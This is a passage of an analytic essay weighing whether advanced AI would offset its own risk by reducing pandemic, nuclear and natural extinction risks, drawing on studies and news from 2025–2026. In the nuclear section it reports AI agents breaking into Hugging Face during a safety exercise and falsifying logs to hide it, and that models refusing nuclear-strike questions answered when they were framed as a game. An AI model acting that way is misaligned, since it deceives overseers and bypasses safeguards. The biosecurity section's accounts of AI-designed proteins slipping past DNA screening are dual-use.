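The result depends on the model's assumption that an AI that works as intended removes all background risk forever. If it removes only a fraction f of that risk, then over any fixed period fb replaces b in the formula for the launch point. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, safety progress of 10% a year and an AI that removes a quarter of the background risk, developers should wait until the transition risk is about 0.25%.

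The model also suggests that threatened governments will launch too early. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, while humanity's background risk is only 0.1%. The government would launch at a transition risk of 9%, though humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Safety research could then backfire, because a technique that cut the transition risk from 20% to 8% might lead the government to launch at once instead of waiting.

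### How fast does safety research work?

McAleese makes a similar comparison but estimates the quantities directly. He guesses that an AI much more capable than any human, built in 2022, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that about 50 years of research would bring this chance close to zero. Each year of delay would therefore reduce that risk by about one percentage point.

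He then divides background risk into two kinds. State risks, such as nuclear war and asteroids, build up as long as humanity remains vulnerable. Step risks come with a new technology, such as the ability to engineer a deadly virus. Using Ord's figures, he finds that another year of state risk adds only about 0.003 points, roughly 1/300 of what a year of research removes. If state risks were the only other danger, humanity could wait a thousand years.

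The step risks are more important. McAleese estimates that they total about 8% this century, not far below Ord's 10% for AI. If advanced AI arrived first, it might protect humanity from the others, leaving only the transition to AI to survive. But rushing to develop AI first leaves less time to make it safe, and McAleese thinks this could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow the other dangerous technologies, which would also let AI arrive first but without increasing the risk from AI.

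Spreading his 8% evenly over a century adds about 0.08 points a year, only a twelfth of what he expects from a year of safety research. To argue for hurrying, someone would have to believe that the other technologies will arrive soon and all at once, or that safety research is much slower than he thinks.

An older calculation by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, shows how much the speed of research matters. It used a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. AI accounted for five percentage points of that, leaving 14 for everything else. Spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, the other risks came to about 0.16 points a year. If halving the risk from AI took another 20 years of research, each year of waiting would remove only 0.125 points. That is less than the yearly risk from everything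 else, so on these figures hurrying makes humanity slightly safer.

The two conclusions differ mostly because of the value assigned to a year's research, which is one point for McAleese and an eighth of a point in Open Philanthropy's older example. McAleese says his figure is very uncertain, and Open Philanthropy offered its own only as an illustration. Neither figure is based on a measurement of how quickly research makes AI safer.

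Both calculations also assume that an AI that works as intended would end all the other risks. McAleese says this is true by definition, since an aligned superintelligence, one with the right goals, would be both harmless and powerful enough to eliminate them. But the AI people actually build may not fit that definition. It might do what its owners want while they use it to fight a war. Open Philanthropy listed as one limit of its model that nuclear weapons might remain dangerous.

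It also pointed out that speeding up AI could be useless, depending on which technology would arrive first. If a dangerous form of manufacturing were due in 2060 and AI in 2050, AI would already arrive in time to help, so bringing it forward to 2045 wouldn't reduce the risk from that technology.

### Getting through the danger faster

Some economists argue that faster technological progress makes humanity safer even if it is dangerous in the short run. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) suppose that the risk of catastrophe in any year depends on how advanced technology is. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one, it faces less total risk by passing through quickly.

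For example, suppose a dangerous stage lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2% risk each year. The total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 5%. Stopping technological progress would be worst, since humanity would stay in the dangerous stage until something killed it.

The argument works only if society can reach a safe stage. If the annual risk doesn't eventually fall towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that risk may fall because people spend more on safety as they get richer. Someone who already has plenty to eat gains little from another meal but has a good life to lose. Risk could therefore rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, if its policies respond sensibly to the danger.

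The main argument is also about speeding up every relevant technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only with time. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if technology advances slowly enough for the measures to keep up, but that chance falls to zero if technology outpaces them. Speeding up AI alone could have the same effect if laws, international agreements and safety research don't speed up with it.

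The argument also doesn't work the same way for transition risk, the risk from developing advanced AI itself. Moving faster shortens the time spent exposed to danger, but it doesn't reduce the number of dangerous steps in building advanced AI, and it may make dangers harder to notice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if a dangerous experiment carries the same risk whenever people do it, doing it sooner doesn't change that risk. They find that, without a policy response, the overall effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

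So their argument gives some support to technological progress in general, but much less to hurrying AI, because the danger is AI's own arrival. AI's defenders would need to show that it shortens humanity's exposure to other risks by enough to make up for the risk it adds.

### Longer lives are a different aim

Bostrom reaches a far more permissive result than any of these models. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

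(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but almost none of the benefit comes from preventing extinction. Suppose superintelligence did nothing about ageing and only removed a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. People who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years can expect about 39.2 with that risk. Removing it restores 0.8 years, enough to offset a transition risk of about 2%. The other 95 percentage points of Bostrom's limit come from making people live for centuries.

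Bostrom also considers a smaller gain, in which remaining life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing proves hard to stop. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 33%. Even this gain may be optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a summer 2026 survey, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progressed rapidly and 85 if it progressed slowly. If everyone alive today gained those ten years on top of their remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 20%. Bostrom could answer that the experts underestimate what a superintelligence could do for medicine, but his conclusion would then depend on a medical prediction that most of them don't share.

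Treating the choice as now or never also makes the limit on acceptable risk look higher than it is. Suppose again that safety research reduces transition risk by 10% a year. An average person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. Even if superintelligence gave her 1,400 years, she should wait until the transition risk has fallen to about 19%. Bostrom recognises that waiting can be worthwhile, and in his timing model the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

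Ending ageing would be an enormous good, but a developer who relies on it has to defend it separately. A developer who tells the public that AI will protect humanity from pandemics and nuclear war can't then use the 97% figure to justify the risk.

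## AI and pandemic risk

Pandemics are the most promising place to look for evidence that AI can protect humanity, because researchers already use AI to design vaccines and antibodies. To justify the risk of advanced AI, though, that protection would have to lower the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by more than AI raises it, since a system that helps vaccine designers may also help someone who wants to start an outbreak.

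People can stop or slow a pandemic at several stages. AI could help at all of them, but saving a few days at one stage matters little if the others still take a year.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and many of those companies check orders for dangerous sequences. If a check stops someone from getting the material for a biological weapon, no one has to fight an outbreak from that weapon.

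Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could defeat these checks. They used AI to generate variants of hazardous proteins, more than 75,000 of them according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands got past the screening software. *The Paraphrase Project* explains that the researchers worked with four DNA companies to test the software and write patches for it. GlobalSpec, a trade site, reports that the patched software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The variants existed only as computer predictions, so it's unclear how the proteins would behave if made.

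The patches improved screening, but mostly by repairing a weakness that AI design tools had created, so they don't show that screening is now better than it would have been without AI. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said that predicting what dangerous new proteins people might create is a significant challenge still to come.

Screening also works only where companies use it. Suppose four in five dangerous orders go to companies that screen, and their software catches 97% of those. Screening then catches 77.6% of all dangerous orders. Perfect software would raise that to 80%, while getting every company to use the existing software would raise it to 97%. Better AI could improve the software, but getting every company to screen requires a law.

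### Detecting an outbreak

AI can search hospital records, sewage tests and news reports for signs of a new disease. Early warnings are valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a warning one week earlier reaches doctors when there are about 38% as many cases.

An AI warning system should be credited only with the days of warning it adds to existing surveillance. In December 2019, an automated system called HealthMap and a network of human experts called ProMED issued alerts about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan within about an hour of each other. The Chinese government didn't lock down the city for another three weeks, and many other governments waited until March. An earlier alert does little good if nobody acts on it, and governments are less likely to act on a system that often raises false alarms.

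AI may be more useful once a virus is spreading. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* describes EVEscape, a tool that estimates how well new variants will evade existing immunity so that vaccine designers can prepare for them. Such tools still depend on people to collect samples and share what they find.

### Designing vaccines and antibodies

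In 2026 the University of Cambridge announced the results of the first human trial of a vaccine against sarbecoviruses, the group of coronaviruses that includes those that cause SARS and Covid-19. Researchers used machine learning to design the vaccine's antigen, the part the immune system learns to attack, from the genetic sequences of many related viruses. They hope that one vaccine can protect people against the whole group, including viruses that haven't yet infected anyone.

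The trial gave the vaccine to 39 healthy adults and found no significant side effects. According to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, antibodies that block the Delta and Omicron variants rose slightly, but there was little activity against the original Covid virus or the SARS virus. pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* quotes the researchers as acknowledging that the vaccine hasn't shown "broad or robust neutralising activity".

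It's hard to tell how much of this result is due to the vaccine itself, because all the volunteers had already had two or three doses of a Covid vaccine, and recruitment coincided with waves of Omicron and booster campaigns. The same antigen had done better in guinea pigs. *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* reports that after one dose it produced more antibodies against the SARS virus than a conventional antigen did. But Andrew Pollard, who directs the Oxford Vaccine Group and wasn't involved, points out in MyJoyOnline's *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence* that years of infections have shaped human immune systems, so they differ from those of laboratory mice. A second study, of about 200 people, should provide more evidence.

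Cambridge says this was the first human test of a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) describes SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine approved in 2022, as the first computer-designed medicine to win approval. The two claims are compatible because the Cambridge team designed the antigen, while SKYCovione's designers designed only the carrier. According to *Artificial intelligence directed computational protein design*, that carrier is a tiny computer-designed particle that holds 60 copies of a piece of the natural virus.

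SKYCovione shows that a computer-designed vaccine can be approved, but it arrived more than a year after the first Covid vaccines, so it did little to shorten that pandemic. GBP511, the same institute's vaccine against the wider virus family, has only just entered human trials.

Laboratory work on antibodies has produced some quicker results. *Broad Neutralizing Antibodies Against SARS-CoV-2* describes a project in which a team at Vanderbilt University tested 20 AI-generated antibodies. Nine attached to their target, and two could neutralise several variants of the virus. In another project, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took an antibody that Omicron had made much less effective and restored its potency within three weeks. Doctors could give such antibodies to people who can't wait for a vaccine to work, but these laboratory results don't show that the antibodies would save patients.

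### Trials, factories and clinics

Designing a vaccine was already quick before the recent advances in AI. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. If AI had designed the same vaccine in a second, people would have got it a few days sooner.

The Cambridge vaccine took far longer to test. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine* (2021), the first volunteer joined in December 2021, the last joined in September 2023, and the results came out in May 2026. A trial during an emergency would move much faster, as the Covid trials did. But each volunteer in the Cambridge trial received two doses four weeks apart and then waited another four weeks for the main immune test, and computers cannot shorten those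 eight weeks.

AI could help choose promising candidates, so that fewer trials fail, and it could help find volunteers and analyse the results. If it predicted side effects well enough, regulators might accept smaller trials, but they would first need evidence from trials that its predictions were reliable.

Manufacturing is also slow, but because of the number of doses needed. Two doses each for eight billion people is 16 billion doses, which would take 16 months at a billion a month. AI might find ways to run the factories faster, but somebody still has to build them, supply them with materials and get the doses to people who are willing to take them. A better design can also help. A vaccine that worked after one dose would halve the number needed, and Cambridge says its needle-free method could make mass vaccination faster and easier.

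The best argument for AI is therefore that it could help researchers prepare vaccines *before* a pandemic starts. If a vaccine against a whole family of viruses had already passed its trials, governments could stockpile it, and most of these delays would be over before the outbreak. The Cambridge team is trying to develop such a vaccine but hasn't yet shown that it would protect anyone.

### Help for people who want to cause harm

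An AI system that makes biologists more productive could also make a biological attack more likely. The best evidence on whether such systems help beginners is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026).

In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time without their usual safety filters, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the difference means almost nothing.

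AI did seem to help with some of the steps. Its users got further through the procedures on average, and when Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made no difference or even made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

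The result surprised people who had seen how well AI does on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Practical skill is also hard to learn from text.

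The trial offers limited reassurance. So few people finished in either group that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. On the other hand, the participants had equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, and AI companies would welcome a finding that AI helped little, but the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

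Skilled people might benefit more from AI because they can spot its mistakes. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates did better on planning exercises with the model than with the internet alone, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (an account of tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create *novel* chemical or biological weapons.

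Outsiders can't easily check either of Anthropic's judgements. The admission is more persuasive than the reassurance because it goes against the company's interest. Even below that threshold, the model could be harmful, because an attacker could use an existing weapon.

The gap between written tests and laboratory work is also a reason for caution about the benefits. If a high score on virology questions doesn't show that AI can help a beginner produce a virus, it doesn't show that AI can help a company produce a vaccine either. The cases differ in that vaccine companies employ experts rather than beginners, but a hostile government might employ experts too.

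### Forecasts of the overall effect

Several groups have estimated how AI would change the yearly chance of a severe epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters before and after they learned the results of the Hong trial. Their question also covered outbreaks that cause at least $1 trillion in damage. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker.

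| Source | Assumption | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---:|
| Forecasting Research Institute | None | 0.3% |
| | AI matches a top team of virologists in a written test | 1.5% |
| | AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| | The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before the Hong trial's results | 0.3% |
| | After the Hong trial's results | 0.2% |
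| | A later trial finds that AI makes beginners five times as successful | 0.7% |
| GovAI | Without the AI capabilities below | 0.15% |
| | AI helps many more science graduates to make a virus and plan an attack | 1.0% |

If the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years would rise from about 3% to about 14%.

These forecasts may exaggerate how much a test score matters. By April 2025, o3 had matched the top virologists on the test that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about, although most of the experts it surveyed hadn't expected this until after 2030. If they had meant their answer literally, they should then have raised their forecast to 1.5%. Yet the median forecast in Parry and colleagues' later survey was still 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people, but forecasters probably find a test result less alarming once it has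 happened and no epidemic has followed.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. Their median prediction was that 27% of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks in the Hong trial, more than five times the actual figure. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They expected success with AI to reach only 11% by 2030, but their record gives little reason to be confident in that forecast.

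The forecast is encouraging because it suggests that safeguards could undo most of the extra danger. But 0.4% is still above the 0.3% risk that experts gave with no special assumption about AI. Part of the protection comes from making DNA companies check their customers and orders, which governments could require even without advanced AI, and the risk might then fall below 0.3%. So the experts' figures suggest that safeguards make AI less dangerous, but they don't suggest that AI with safeguards makes the world safer than it would otherwise be.

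None of the figures in the table is based on the assumption that AI will give the world much better vaccines or earlier warnings. Someone who thinks it will can reasonably expect the total risk to be lower than these forecasts. They would still need to estimate the reduction and compare it with the help AI gives attackers.

### Fewer deaths or a lower chance of extinction

We can learn little about extinction from evidence about epidemics that kill a very small share of humanity. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a disaster, but it kills only about one person in 80,000. In GovAI's scenario, AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic and causes 12,000 more expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is less than 0.02% of humanity.

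AI could therefore save many lives without making extinction noticeably less likely. Suppose two pandemics this century would each kill ten million people, and AI would halve the deaths. It would save ten million lives, but neither pandemic would have wiped out humanity.

Defenders of AI can still count those lives as a benefit. Ten million people are 0.125% of the world's eight billion, so if all lives count equally and the multiplier is 1, saving them could offset a transition risk of about 0.125%. Saving them would offset only a small part of a risk of several per cent, and even less if extinction is also bad because it prevents future generations from existing.

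In an extinction-level pandemic, vaccinating most of the world would save the most lives, but only a small part of the population has to survive for the species to continue. A vaccine for 100,000 people would barely change the number of deaths in a pandemic that killed nearly everyone else, yet it might prevent extinction. Fast vaccine design is therefore more valuable than it seems in an ordinary pandemic, because the slowest stages of manufacture and distribution matter less.

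However, a disease that could kill everyone would probably also close the laboratories and factories that make vaccines. Isolated communities, good protective equipment and shelters might keep enough people alive without a vaccine, in which case AI adds much less to humanity's chance of survival than it appears to.

### Specialised tools and general AI

Most of the successes described here came from specialised tools. The Cambridge team used machine learning to design one antigen, and the Vanderbilt model generates antibodies. Neither required a system that can run a company or develop its own successor. The Hong trial tested general AI models, but with beginners, and found at most a modest benefit.

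OpenAI has tested GPT-5 on real laboratory work with a biosecurity start-up and reports early signs that the model can help scientists. But OpenAI also says that in biology, "most advances depend on experimental execution, iteration, and empirical validation". A more intelligent system might need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

Advanced AI should be credited only with the benefit it adds to that of specialised tools. Suppose that such tools, along with better screening laws, would cut the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics by 40%, and that adding advanced AI would increase the cut to 50%. If that risk is 1 in 30 this century, as Ord estimates, adding advanced AI would lower humanity's chance of extinction by about 0.33 percentage points, compared with the 10% risk he attributes to AI.

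We can't tell from a trial of one vaccine in 39 people whether a superintelligence would design vaccines for every dangerous family of viruses, run the factories and catch attackers before they act. Defenders of advanced AI could say that it might, and that 50% is therefore far too low. A more informative test would give the best general AI to some experienced vaccine teams but not to others, and compare how long they take to produce a vaccine that protects animals, though even that would measure only the AI we have now.

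## AI, nuclear war and other extinction risks

Preventing a nuclear war, unlike vaccinating a population, requires the cooperation of rival countries, because a launch by either side could start one. Most of the ways AI might reduce this risk therefore depend on what governments that distrust each other are willing to do with it.

### How AI might prevent a nuclear war

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right; sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellites' sensors. An AI system that compared satellite and radar data within seconds might catch such errors more reliably than a tired officer.

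It's hard to show that such a system would also recognise a real attack. Developers could train it on records of false alarms, but there are no records of a real nuclear missile attack. A program that classified every alarm as false would have been right every time so far, but no government would use it because it would miss a real attack.

AI that reduces false alarms could still raise the risk of a mistaken launch if it leads commanders to trust the warnings more. Suppose a country has ten false alarms a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading it to launch, so the risk is about 1% a decade. If AI cuts the alarms to one a decade, but commanders trust the system so much that a false alarm has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a launch, the risk doubles to 2%. However good a country's own system is, its people are also still in danger from an adversary's false alarms.

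AI could also help governments check that their rivals are keeping to arms agreements, as Rendall and colleagues suggest. It could, for example, search satellite photographs for new missile silos. But it can't count warheads inside a bunker unless the host government lets inspectors or sensors in. Each side would also have to accept findings from software that the other might have tampered with.

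Better monitoring is most useful to governments that want an agreement but fear cheating. It's doubtful that nuclear-armed states currently want one. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that a review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. In October, 150 countries supported a UN resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to meet their obligation to negotiate disarmament. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

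AI might give leaders better advice in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues note that it might be less prone to the emotions and mental limitations that lead people to misjudge their enemies. But emotions can also prevent wars. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) argues that intense fear lay behind Kennedy's and Khrushchev's responses to the Cuban missile crisis, and that a language model has no such fear. So leaders would need an adviser whose judgement was good for reasons other than fear, and they would need to listen to it.

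The last hope is that AI could help states negotiate. Two governments may both prefer a deal to war but fail to agree because each fears the other will break the deal once it is stronger. Rendall and colleagues say that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments. Perhaps both sides could inspect a system that controlled access to certain weapons, though each would have to be sure the other had no secret stockpile.

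A device that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. Payne mentions experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control over whether to carry them out. A government could use such a system to guarantee that it won't attack, or to back a demand for a province.

### How AI might cause one

AI could leave leaders with less time to think. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare, and that some governments might let automated systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They think this could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the precedent of the "dead hand", a system the Soviet Union built so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

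AI could also help one side find the weapons the other needs to retaliate. Suppose a country keeps four nuclear-armed submarines at sea, and an enemy has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all four is 1 in 10,000. If AI raised the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all four would be about 66%.

An attacker would still face a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survived to destroy its cities. James Fearon also doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. However, the submarines' owner might not want to rely on their survival, and might launch early if it expected to lose its deterrent in the first hour of a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fear was unjustified. AI can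 reduce the risk of war only if it works and governments trust it, but a government's mere suspicion that it works can increase the risk.

Cyberattacks are dangerous for a similar reason. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems, or might find an intruder and wrongly conclude that an attack was about to begin. AI could strengthen cyber defences, but AI agents have already broken into ordinary computer systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Breaking into a nuclear command system would presumably be much harder, but if officials found an agent in one, they might have only minutes to decide whether a foreign government had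 sent it.

Competition over AI might also lead to war. AI is harder for governments to count than missiles and planes, and tests of what it can do are unreliable, so two states could both expect to win. Or one state might expect its rival to build a superintelligence within two years and prefer to fight before then. A nuclear war that started this way would be part of the transition risk, since the effort to build advanced AI would have caused the deaths. It could also happen before any AI could protect people.

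### What language models do in simulated crises

Governments are exploring the use of language models in defence, so researchers have begun to test how the models behave in imaginary nuclear crises. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival superpowers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

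At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a large attack on the enemy's homeland. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
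|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated its actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

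Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a simpler test. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios and repeated every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

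GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. The gap arises partly because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 choices in each. If every choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games themselves, in which a model faced an aggressive opponent and sometimes a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the scenarios also differed in other ways.

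The models' advice was also unstable. For 57% of the escalation questions, a model didn't give the same answer all five times. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

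Small changes in presentation can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and wins by launching them. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a strike, but all nine tested models answered when it was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

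These results are a good reason not to rely on such models in a crisis, but they aren't forecasts of what a government would do with AI. A player that refuses to concede in a game doesn't risk losing a real city, as a president might. Some of Payne's scenarios also encouraged boldness by telling players that their opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no way to ask for more information or consult an ally, and didn't compare their answers with human ones, though they cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear weapons, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

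Developers might train future models to be more restrained, but restraint on one side may not be enough. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and it lost all four it played against other models. Payne thinks its opponents exploited its caution. When it played against itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. If real crises work the same way, a cautious AI adviser makes a country safer only if its rival is cautious too.

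### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that a person, not a machine, will decide whether to launch, according to Jensen and colleagues. India repeated the principle at a UN debate on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

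These promises are worth having, but they mostly concern the final decision. Suppose an AI system reports with 97% confidence that an attack is under way, and a president has six minutes to respond. She would still make the final decision, but she would have little basis for rejecting the system's assessment.

Other countries would also struggle to check whether a government was keeping its promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no one can currently verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. Two states could sign an arms agreement and each still rely on a model that neither fully understood.

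The United States and China have started to discuss some of these dangers. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American and Chinese announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't mention nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November.

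On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

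The incident channel could prevent a war by letting one government explain that a rogue AI agent, not its army, had broken into the other's computers. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents and agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These measures mainly depend on officials answering calls and believing what they are told, and they don't require advanced AI.

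### Asteroids, volcanoes and dangers nobody has foreseen

Natural disasters add very little to the case for building advanced AI because they are unlikely to end humanity. McAleese cites Toby Ord's estimates that the risk of existential catastrophe per century is about 1 in a million from asteroids and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. Even if AI removed every natural risk for a century, that would offset only a 0.01% risk of catastrophe from the transition to advanced AI. McAleese calculates that delaying AI by a year adds about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, while he expects a year of safety research to remove about one percentage point of AI risk.

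The length of human history supports low estimates like these. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each century, we would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we could only observe a history in which we survived. But a typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which also suggests a risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century.

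Even without AI, money for more telescopes and missions would do a lot to protect people from asteroids. More intelligence isn't the main thing needed, because astronomers already find asteroids with telescopes, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. New ideas would be more valuable against supervolcanoes, because nobody knows how to stop a huge eruption. But much of the danger is that ash and gas would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and governments already know how to store food.

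Dangers from technologies that nobody has invented yet are much more important, because Ord gives them far higher probabilities. A system that predicted how people could misuse an invention might give society time to prepare, but advanced AI would also speed up invention. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. Governments would then have a tenth of the time to make laws and treaties for whatever people invented. AI could speed up work on technical defences, but it's less clear that it could make parliaments and rival states agree ten times faster.

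### Removing every risk at once

Defenders of AI can object to assessing its benefits one danger at a time. Today's vaccine tools and crisis simulations may be unimpressive, but an aligned superintelligence would be much better than people at science, engineering and diplomacy. It could design vaccines, track asteroids, settle disputes and notice new dangers, all in the same few years. If so, adding up small improvements from existing systems greatly underestimates AI's potential benefits.

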